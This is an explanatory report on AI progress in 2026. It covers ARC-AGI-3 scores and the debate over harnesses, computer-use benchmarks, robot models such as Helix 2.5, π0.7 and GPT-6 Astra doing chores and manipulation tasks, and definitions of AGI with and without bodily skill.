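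ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. It states in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that some people solved each game, not that everyone solved them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten players for the game tu93, nine of whom finished all nine levels. Of the ten listed for sp80, only two finished all six levels, and three completed only one.

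The scoring rewards players who learn from few actions. The score for each level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

According to The Decoder, an AI that takes 100 actions when the human baseline is 10 scores 1% instead of 10%. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. The score must also be capped at 100%, since a system that needed half as many actions as the baseline would otherwise score 400%.

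A score of 100% requires better performance than a typical person's. The Decoder reported at the launch that the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's later analysis of GPT-6 Astra uses the median player among those who completed the level, which is less demanding but still leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. By that estimate, a model scoring about 50% would match a typical person.

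### Scores since the launch

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, several models scored close to 100%.

ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

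| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores from October and November come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the organisation's annual results. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't name a harness. It is probably an adapter score, because the page's figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra are adapter scores.

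With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than people.

Counting actions favours a player that thinks before it moves. For a person, pressing a button is often the easiest way to find out what it does, and the extra press takes almost no effort. But nobody had told the models how the scoring worked, so they weren't saving actions to improve their scores.

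### How GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's rules

In the game s5i5, the player uses controls on the grid to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes on the game, which refers to each colour by a number. ARC Prize published several examples:

- **The controls:** `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` records where to click for each operation. The first entry apparently shortens mechanism 9 and the last lengthens mechanism 14.
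- **The current state:** `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` records the level, how far the hub has turned, and the length of each mechanism.
- **The plan:** `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` lists changes to make in order.

With the controls and the current state written down, the model can work out where a series of clicks will lead before making any of them. The plan lengthens mechanism 8 and then shortens it again, presumably because mechanism 10 can only move while 8 is out of the way. A player that always chose the move that seemed to bring it closest to the goal would probably miss this sequence.

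ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, the model first wrote a program to find a route, then one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

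This result bears on LeCun's case for world models because GPT-6 Astra, a language model, built something that predicted the effects of its own actions in a game it had never seen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result vindicating but says the key question is how robust the ability is. The games are an easy case because a few short rules describe them completely, which would not be possible for something like a wet towel.

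### Whether the harness or the model earns the gain

OpenAI began investigating the harness in July, because GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on puzzle games. It found two causes of the low score. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, a process it calls compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before.

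Chollet accepted part of the criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if any customer can use them. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the harness accounts for most of the score. Its best evidence is ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort.

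| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did better with the adapter at the lowest setting than in the standard harness at the highest. The top row is hard to explain if the adapter helps mainly by preserving private reasoning, since the model should produce little or none at that setting. Keeping a fuller record of the game may matter more than preserving the reasoning.

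But the adapter is useful only with a good enough model. With much the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, whereas GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC Prize's unpublished games. Scores in the standard harness also rose from below 1% to 81.2% in eight months, which better memory can't explain. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the adapter makes the comparison with them fairer, and it adds no knowledge of the games. Its scores are therefore reasonable evidence of what the model can do.

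Scores from purpose-built systems are harder to interpret. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reports 99.95% with the same model. Claude Opus 5 evidently had more of the necessary ability than its standard score indicated. But designers can study the public games, so they may build some of their own understanding of what the games require into the software.

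*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The system tries short batches of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files. It doesn't adjust the model's weights on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in those files and the prompt. Frieder attributes the score to the combined effect of many design and training choices.

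A model can't have memorised solutions to unpublished games, but it could have practised on similar ones. If a developer trained a model on thousands of puzzle games that come without instructions, ARC-AGI-3 would test it on new games of a familiar type. ARC-AGI-3 was probably a new kind of task for the models of March 2026, but outsiders can't tell how far that is still true in November. A score of 100% shows much less about generalisation if the model has practised on similar games.

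### What the games cost to play

GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,000 human attempts, even if every attempt had earned the $5 bonus. In the standard harness, the run at maximum reasoning effort cost less ($26,098) than the run with no reasoning ($49,791), perhaps because more reasoning led to fewer wasted moves.

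ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, based on 90 minutes of thinking at 20 watts (0.03 kilowatt-hours) and normal electricity prices. Comparing this with the price of running a model exaggerates the difference, because that price also covers chips, buildings and profit. The price also depends heavily on the system. Frieder's ran for nine hours on one graphics card.

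GPT-6 Astra is efficient in the number of actions it needs, which is what matters for Chollet's measure, but it is much less cost-efficient.

### The limits of closed and predictable games

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is not claiming the model is AGI. It points out that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike the real world. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require systems to create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

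Deterministic rules make learning much easier. If a button always does the same thing in the same situation, one press is enough to find out what it does. If it fails 30% of the time, a player who presses it once has a 30% chance of concluding that it does nothing, and needs three presses to bring that risk below 3%. A system that learns from very few actions has an advantage in ARC-AGI-3, but it might settle on a wrong rule in a noisy environment. The test can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would notice the noise and try again.

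The games also make few demands on perception. In OpenAI's tests, the model received each grid as text that stated the colour of every square, so it couldn't misjudge a size or lose track of a line. GPT-5.6 Sol has finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screen images alone, although players have written a great deal about that game online. It has also completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended, but the game is a sequel, so much of it may have been familiar.

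### Working on a computer

Ordinary computer work is messier than ARC-AGI-3, because a model has to read a crowded screen, find the right menu, and recover when a program behaves unexpectedly. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests such work, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. Locating things on the screen has become less of an obstacle. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

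GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 does not show that it has reached the human level, although people completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld of 2024. OSWorld 2.0 has different tasks, and OpenAI's figure includes partial credit, so a model could get the same score while leaving many tasks unfinished. To compare the model with people, researchers would have to give people the new tasks and mark them in the same way.

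OpenAI also used an offline version of the test, which removes some real-world complications, such as websites that change or fail to load. Still, the tasks take many steps in software designed for people and are closer to real work than a puzzle game is. Rising scores on this test are some evidence that the models' progress isn't limited to games.

### Everyday tasks in a simulated home

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on chores and games that young children learn. Each model controlled a virtual person in a three-dimensional house. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 24.5 out of 100, and GPT-5 averaged 21.5.

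| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a gift | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Counting objects in a room | 48.0 | 36.0 |
| Setting a table | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| Tidying a room | 22.8 | 16.0 |
| Packing for a trip | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| Building with blocks | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Doing a jigsaw puzzle | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Finding out what buttons do | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The models did best at choosing gifts, which mostly requires knowing what people like. The jigsaw scores may be no better than chance. All 17 models scored between 4.5% and 8%. Placing the pieces at random puts one piece in the right position on average, which would be about 6% of a 16-piece puzzle.

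The tasks mainly required the models to decide what to do and in what order, and the models were bad at it. Clumsiness can't explain the low scores, since the software supplied ready-made actions, such as walking to an object and picking it up. Poor vision can explain only part of them, because for most tasks the models also received a list of the objects with their colours and positions.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the models no separate memory system, which, judging by the early ARC-AGI-3 scores, could have hurt their performance a lot. They also assumed people could do the tasks reliably, and did not measure a human baseline. Because the tasks give partial credit for neatness or for packing the right things, it is hard to guess what an adult would score, though it would surely be far above 25.

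All 17 models are now old. The button task is the closest to ARC-AGI-3, because the model has to press buttons and work out which lights, fans or doors they control. Since GPT-6 Astra and later models do similar tasks almost perfectly in the games, the score of 3.3 is probably out of date. The gains on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that newer models would also be better at long series of steps. It is harder to guess how much better they would be at packing or tidying, which have no hidden rule to discover and depend more on judging what belongs where.

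### Time pressure and continuous movement

The models have shown that they can work out unknown rules and an unstated goal from a few actions, and plan from what they have learned, if the environment waits for them to act and behaves consistently. No leading model could do this in March. It is one important part of interactive competence, and the part that critics of benchmarks had most reason to doubt.

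The evidence doesn't cover acting under time pressure. ARC-AGI-3 does not count thinking time, and *Pokémon FireRed* and *Slay the Spire 2* wait for the player to choose. A model that takes 40 minutes over a computer task might still be useful in an office, but it would be too slow to catch a towel sliding off a shelf.

It also doesn't extend to continuous movement. A click at (49,18) either hits the control or misses it, but someone gripping a wet glass has to keep adjusting how hard they squeeze, or the glass may slip or break. No list of separate moves captures this, and the simulated home avoided the problem by supplying a ready-made grip.

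*Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) includes continuous robot control and *Overcooked*, a game in which two players have to coordinate in a kitchen. GPT-5 struggled with the game, but the test counted only exact matches with recorded actions as correct, so a sensible move that differed from the recording was marked as a mistake. For robot control, the test measured how far the predicted movement was from the recorded one. A robot can reach for a glass along many different paths, and a small error that makes no difference on the way there may matter a great deal at the rim. Comparing movements with a recording also can't measure whether the robot would break the glass, because that depends on what it does next.

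## Whether the models' abilities carry over to robots

Researchers have to run a robot to find out whether it would break the glass. By late 2026 they had connected multimodal models to robots in two main ways. In the first, developers train a model further on recorded movements to make a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In the second, they leave the model unchanged and let it call motor skills that separate software carries out, such as walking to a sink or picking up a carton. Robots of both kinds have done chores in rooms they had never entered, but they still fail too often to do a day's housework unsupervised.

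### How a vision-language-action model produces movements

The American start-up Physical Intelligence announced a model of this kind in *π0.7* (2026), and The Decoder describes its two parts. Building and running such a model goes roughly as follows:

1. The developers start with a model that has already learned from text and images. For π0.7 this is a version of Gemma 3 with four billion parameters.
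2. They attach a smaller network, called an action expert, that generates the movements. In π0.7 it has 860 million parameters.
3. They train the model on demonstrations, which people usually record by steering a robot remotely. Given the camera images and the instruction, the model learns to predict what the person made the robot do next.
4. In use, the robot carries out a short series of predicted movements, takes new images, and repeats the process.

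A list of numbers represents each movement, much as a token represents a word. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 numbers for a two-armed robot. Each hand has three for its position, four for its orientation and one for how far its gripper is open. The same numbers can describe a person's hands if the distance between thumb and index finger replaces the gripper opening, so a video of someone folding laundry can help train a robot that has grippers instead of fingers.

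Large networks are too slow to control every movement, so some developers divide the work. In the original *Helix*, from the humanoid-robot company Figure, one network interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster one sends movement commands 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a further layer for balance and whole-body motion, trained in simulation and on more than 1,000 hours of human movement. This layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Helix 02 also uses touch and the robot's joint positions as inputs, which ordinary multimodal models do not.

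### Helix 2.5 in thirty unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026 Figure published a test of its new robot model, Helix 2.5, in unfamiliar homes. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoid robots running the model, without collecting any data there beforehand. In each trial, a robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task in time and nobody had to step in for safety.

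Figure ran the same trials with a version of the model that had not trained on Index, the company's collection of recorded human behaviour. 박 (2026) gives the counts in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
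| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text rounds the 8% up to 9%. The gap is far too large to be chance, and the two versions differed only in Index, so this is good evidence that recordings of people help robots. Figure ran the test itself, though blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

Figure calls the result zero-shot, but only the homes and objects were new to the model. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that Figure had trained the model on each chore with data from other places, and used a separate version for each chore. No chore made up more than 1.9% of Index, but that can still be a lot of data. Index grows by about 35 minutes of human behaviour every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's intake is about 960 hours.

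Helix 2.5 is also limited evidence about multimodal language models, because Figure trained it from random weights on Index alone, whereas Helix 02 started from a pre-trained vision-language model. If anything, its success suggests that a robot can cope with new homes without first learning from text and pictures from the internet.

Two people who work on competing robots criticised the result, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics pointed to the 183 failures and wrote that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday's own model had folded clothes in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. But each of those attempts involved one garment, while Figure's robots had to fold four towels in a row. If every towel has the same independent chance of success, a 62% success rate for four towels means about 89% for each.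 Sunday's rate would give 96% for four garments, which is still much higher than 62%. By the same calculation, finishing all 14 toys 40% of the time means a success rate of about 94% for each toy, which is better than for the towels.

Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoids, went further and said the figures prove that robots trained by imitation do not generalise. For Ensslen, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place. This standard combines generalisation with reliability. A robot that drops a third of its towels both where it was trained and in new places is unreliable, but it performs no worse after moving. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 did about as well in the 30 new homes as Helix 02 had done at the one site where Figure collected its data, and needed half as much data for the chores. That suggests many of the failures would have happened anywhere. However,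 the two are different models, and testing Helix 2.5 in a home it had trained in would be more informative.

### A new tablecloth and a sweet potato

Ma and colleagues measured how much a change of scene affects a model's performance. They trained a model on 50,000 hours of first-person video, then on robot demonstrations recorded in uncluttered simulated scenes. On the same tasks, it succeeded 92.08% of the time in uncluttered scenes and 68.88% of the time when the simulator randomised the scene.

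A second model, whose pre-training also included recordings of robots, fell only from 92.70% to 84.60%. The robot data probably explains part of the improvement, but this model also received a picture of the desired result, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

Physical trials show that small changes in a robot's surroundings can make it fail. When Ma and colleagues changed the tablecloth and the lighting in four tasks, a model trained without the human video succeeded 2.5% of the time, and one trained with it succeeded 67.5% of the time. In another experiment, robots attempted 20 tasks with no further training. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot recordings raised their success rate from 20.0% to 30.5%, a real gain, but they still failed more than two attempts in three.

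Physical Intelligence makes the stronger claim that π0.7 can combine skills from different tasks to do something new. According to Live in the Future, the training data contained only two recordings involving an air fryer. In one, a robot pushed the machine shut, and in the other, a different robot put a plastic bottle inside. π0.7 still cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer. It also folded laundry on a type of robot for which it had no recordings of folding.

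We would expect this result if knowledge from text and pictures carries over to robots, since Gemma 3's training data presumably included a lot about air fryers. But π0.7 had also learned to open, close and place other objects, which may have helped, and cooking a sweet potato is only one example, however surprising. A stricter test would train the same model without Gemma 3's pre-training and check whether it could still cook the sweet potato.

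There is more evidence that the models are useful in ordinary work. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that an earlier model, π0.6, ran a laundry robot at a dry cleaner's without human help 92% of the time. That figure measures how rarely people had to step in, so it can't be compared with Helix 2.5's task completion rate. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers use its latest models and fine-tune them with their own data. Many customers evidently still need their own data, even with a general model.

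### Calling ready-made skills

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, asked whether a capable general model makes the trained movement network unnecessary. They connected GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in a kitchen it had never seen. The system works in four steps:

1. The robot explores. Astra chooses where it should go and look, while cameras and a laser scanner record the room.
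2. Astra uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of the kitchen, which serves as a memory of things that are out of view.
3. Someone gives an instruction, and Astra picks a skill and a target. The skills include walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer.
4. Existing software carries out the skill and returns the result. If the grasp failed, Astra can try again or do something else.

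In one demonstration, a person asked the robot to fetch some forgotten medicine and throw out a spoiled carton. The robot used its stored images to find the closed drawer that held the medicine, opened it with its right hand, handed over the medicine, and then threw the carton away with its left hand. In another demonstration, it gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away several cartons.

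No part of the system had trained in that kitchen, so this is evidence that what Astra learned about rooms and errands carries over to a robot, but two demonstrations can't show how often it would succeed. The robot could also use only the skills on its list. If Astra's plan included folding a towel, for example, the robot could not do it without a folding skill.

A year earlier, models had been bad even at deciding what to do. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs (2025) tested this separately from movement in *Butter-Bench*, by giving language models control of a simple wheeled robot. They divided the request "pass the butter" into five subtasks, which involved finding the package, navigating and responding to people. For the human baseline, people steered the robot from a computer through the same controls (*LLM robots can't pass butter*). People averaged 95%, and the best models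 40%.

Because people used the same wheels and camera, the robot's limitations can't explain the gap. Models tuned for reasoning about the physical world did no better than the others. The six models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to DIGITIMES, so the scores are as dated as those from the simulated home. They still show that the models of late 2025 would seldom, if ever, have managed the errand in HomeBody's kitchen.

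Models can also write programs for new skills instead of choosing skills from a list. In Drone-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, an AI agent writes the program that makes a drone find a target and follow it. The finished program can react faster than the model that wrote it. Anthropic, which worked with Andon Labs on the project, expects models to soon use off-the-shelf robots almost as easily as coding agents use software. This approach suits finding and following a target because a camera image and a few rules are enough. Rules for pulling a fitted sheet over the corner of a mattress would be much harder to write.

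### A general model that moves the arm itself

Within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release in September, people found that it could operate a robot without ready-made skills. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave it a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra looked at each painting it made, adjusted, and produced a good likeness after a few attempts. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) explains that Astra chooses where the gripper should go and conventional software calculates the joint angles.

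The same article reports a trial in which Astra put a red block into a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20 attempts. Both tasks require recognising an object and moving it to the right place, but the puzzle piece must also be lined up precisely. A person would feel the edge catch and nudge the piece. *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) reports that Xu Huazhe, who founded a Chinese robotics company, found a similar pattern. Astra could pick up chopsticks, turn them and hand them over, but it could not use them to push things, stack boxes or fold clothes.

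That limit moved quickly. The robotics company XDOF runs Ember-0, a test of 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra and, two months later, 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. With 480 attempts, chance moves such an average by only about two percentage points. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts, though spreading out a T-shirt is easier than folding one. XDOF did not build the models it tests, so its results are more independent than the robot companies' own figures.

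Choosing from a list of skills can be less reliable than controlling a robot directly. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a study for the data company Toloka, Toropov (2026) compared several ways of controlling a two-armed robot. When Astra used camera images to move the arms directly, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two tests, compared with 30% for conventional software. When it had to select preset motions from written descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on the easier test. A description can't convey that a cup stands slightly too close to a wall. HomeBody reduces this problem by letting Astra pick out targets in the camera image.

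The main drawback is speed. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that one of Astra's decisions took 18.56 seconds, and that Astra once took four hours and $55 to put a pen in a pen holder. A worker on one BMW production line has 37 seconds to load a part, which is enough time for about two decisions at that speed. A four-legged robot needs 50 commands a second to walk, and one lasted five seconds when someone tried to have Astra control it.

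One remedy is to have a fast vision-language-action model propose movements and have Astra reject any that make no sense. In a test that 数智前线 describes, this raised the faster model's success rate from 5.83% to 25.83% without any new training. That is still low, but the improvement shows that the two kinds of model have different strengths.

### Three chores in a row

A robot's chances shrink over a series of chores as they do over the steps of one task. If it succeeds at each of *n* independent chores with probability *p*, it completes them all with probability *pⁿ*. For Helix 2.5's 56%, three chores give

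0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 0.18

so the robot would get through all three about 18% of the time. Over twenty chores, it would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. To finish twenty chores 95% of the time, it would need a rate of

0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.997

or 99.7% on each chore. In other words, it could fail about once in 400 chores, where it now fails almost every other time.

Success on one chore is probably not independent of success on the next. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time in half of the homes and 22% of the time in the other half. The average is still 56%, but it would complete three chores in a row in about 37% of homes, rather than the 18% that independence implies. The robot would be fairly useful in the easier homes and of little use in the rest.

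A robot that notices its failures can also try again. With a 56% chance of success on each attempt, two attempts would raise the success rate to 81%, and eight would raise it above 99.7%. Helix 2.5 already does some of this within a task, stepping back or walking round the bed when a grip goes wrong. But retrying helps only if the causes of failure vary and the first attempt did no damage, as when the robot drops a towel rather than a glass.

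The required success rate also depends on how serious a failure is. Leaving one toy on the floor counts as a failure in Figure's test, but most parents would still be happy with the robot. They would be alarmed if it worked safely around a toddler only 99.7% of the time.

### How much robot data exists

Developers of language models could use text that people had already written, but almost nobody recorded robot movements until developers began paying for it. LeCun puts the training text for a large language model at 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 1.5 billion hours to read at 250 words a minute. The collections of robot movement data are much smaller.

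*RDT2*, a model designed to control different robots without retraining, learned from over 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held gripper. A much-cited study of "large behavior models", robot models trained on many tasks at once, used about 1,700 hours, according to *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation*. Ma and colleagues cite Dyna-2, a model that learned from a million hours of human video.

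| Data | Hours |
|---|---|
| Text for a large language model | 1.5 billion (reading time) |
| Human video for Dyna-2 | 1 million |
| Human video for Open-HumanWAM | 50,000 |
| Robot recordings for Open-HumanWAM | 14,600 |
| Hand-held demonstrations for RDT2 | over 10,000 |
| Demonstrations for large behavior models | 1,700 |

An hour of reading and an hour of folding don't contain comparable amounts of information, so the ratios mean little. Still, the text is about 100,000 times larger than the robot recordings, which are expensive because somebody has to operate a robot for every hour. Filming people is much cheaper. Figure says in *Introducing Index* that contributors had uploaded over 16 million videos through its app. Index currently grows each day by about as much as all of Open-HumanWAM's human video, though Ma and colleagues discarded more than half of their raw footage as unusable.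 At that rate, Index would need about 80 years to match the reading time of the text.

Whether a robot needs nearly that much depends on how far other training can substitute for it. In blind, randomised comparisons that included 1,800 runs on real robots, the study of large behavior models found that models first trained on many tasks were more successful and more robust than models trained on a single task. Results from Figure and from Ma and colleagues show that video of humans also helps. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, success under changed conditions rose by a roughly constant amount each time the hours of video grew by a given factor. At that rate, going from 5,000 to 50,000 hours would raise success about as much as going from 500 to 5,000, so steady progress needs rapidly growing amounts of data. Success rose faster when the added video included new tasks and scenes.

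Figure reports a similar trend, but its measure was the error in predicting a robot's next movement, which fell predictably with each of three doublings of the Index data. A smaller error does not guarantee that the robot will fold more towels. Figure's comparison with and without Index shows that the data as a whole helped, but not how much another doubling would help.

The best evidence that text and pictures can replace robot data comes from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI did not build it as a robot model, yet it succeeded in 41% of its attempts in Ember-0. Outsiders can't tell how many recordings of robots its training data contained, and videos of robot arms are common online. Even so, its knowledge of objects and space seems to have replaced many of the demonstrations that developers once expected to need. It has replaced less of the data about contact and force. *OpenWAM* (2026), an open study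 of models that predict both video and movement, also calls for larger and more varied datasets with precise records of the actions.

### New places, new objects and new tasks

The word "generalise" covers quite different achievements in these trials.

| Trial | What was new to the robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 | homes and objects | 56% |
| Open-HumanWAM, four tasks | tablecloth and lighting | 67.5% |
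| Open-HumanWAM, 20 tasks | tasks, with no further training | 30.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra in Ember-0 | tasks, with no training specifically for robots | 41.2% |
| HomeBody | kitchen, and the combination of skills | two demonstrations |
| π0.7 | cooking in an air fryer | one demonstration |

Robots can now do familiar chores with new objects in new places. Figure's test of Helix 2.5 is the clearest evidence because Figure changed both the home and the objects, ran 420 trials and gave no partial credit. Two years ago most robots worked only where their developers had collected data. Physical Intelligence was already testing an earlier model, π0.5, in new homes in April 2025, so this progress has been fairly continuous.

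There is less evidence for new kinds of task, and most of it involves familiar movements in a new order. That is still valuable, because a task like packing a suitcase requires decisions as well as folding, and models like Astra are good at those decisions. In one experiment described by 机器之心, Wenli Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and Astra did the task with a robot arm on its first attempt. People often learn chores this way. But watching someone else may not be enough when a task needs a new way of handling something, such as easing the zip of an overfull suitcase past a trapped sleeve.

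## Whether "human level" includes bodily skill, and what forecasts assume

A model could plan perfectly how to pack a suitcase and still be unable to close the zip. Whether it has reached human level depends on whether the definition includes bodily skill, and the best-known definitions of AGI differ on this. The choice of definition also affects forecasts, because two people who expect the same technical progress can give dates ten years apart if only one of them requires bodily skill.

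### Definitions with and without a body

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate systems on performance and generality. To count as "Competent AGI", a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In their scheme, physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. They point out that most earlier definitions also leave out physical ability, and that machines' physical abilities lag behind their other abilities. The lag can't justify the exclusion, because leaving out whatever machines do worst makes any target easier to reach.

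According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this scheme treats every system as either narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality instead, but even the highest covers only cognitive tasks.

*ARC-AGI-3* uses a much broader definition, the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Read literally, this includes riding a bicycle and kneading dough. But the designers made the test turn-based to keep it from depending on reflexes, so even a perfect score would leave much of the definition untested.

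OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, much of which is physical. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include robots, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. OpenAI has people working on robotics again, so that inference is weaker now.

Other definitions clearly require a body, such as Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" and Gary Marcus's requirement that an AI cook competently in any kitchen. *Physical AI* (2026) defines "physical AGI" as acting effectively across tasks, places and different robot bodies, and learning more where existing knowledge falls short. The requirement to work across different bodies goes beyond human ability, since a person has to control only one.

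Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, describe five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars:

1. The robot does one task, such as grasping, even when the lighting or layout changes.
2. It breaks an instruction into a series of actions it already knows.
3. It handles many kinds of task and reacts partly in real time, but is unreliable at new ones.
4. It copes with a broad range of tasks it has never met.
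5. It meets almost any everyday need, and has self-awareness and an understanding of social relationships.

They placed the robots of 2025 between levels 1 and 2. A robot arm controlled by GPT-6.2 Astra attempts a wider variety of tasks than level 2 covers, but if it is nearly as slow as its predecessor, it reacts too slowly for level 3. Level 5, the top level, requires self-awareness as well as bodily skill, so a robot could do every household chore flawlessly and still not reach it.

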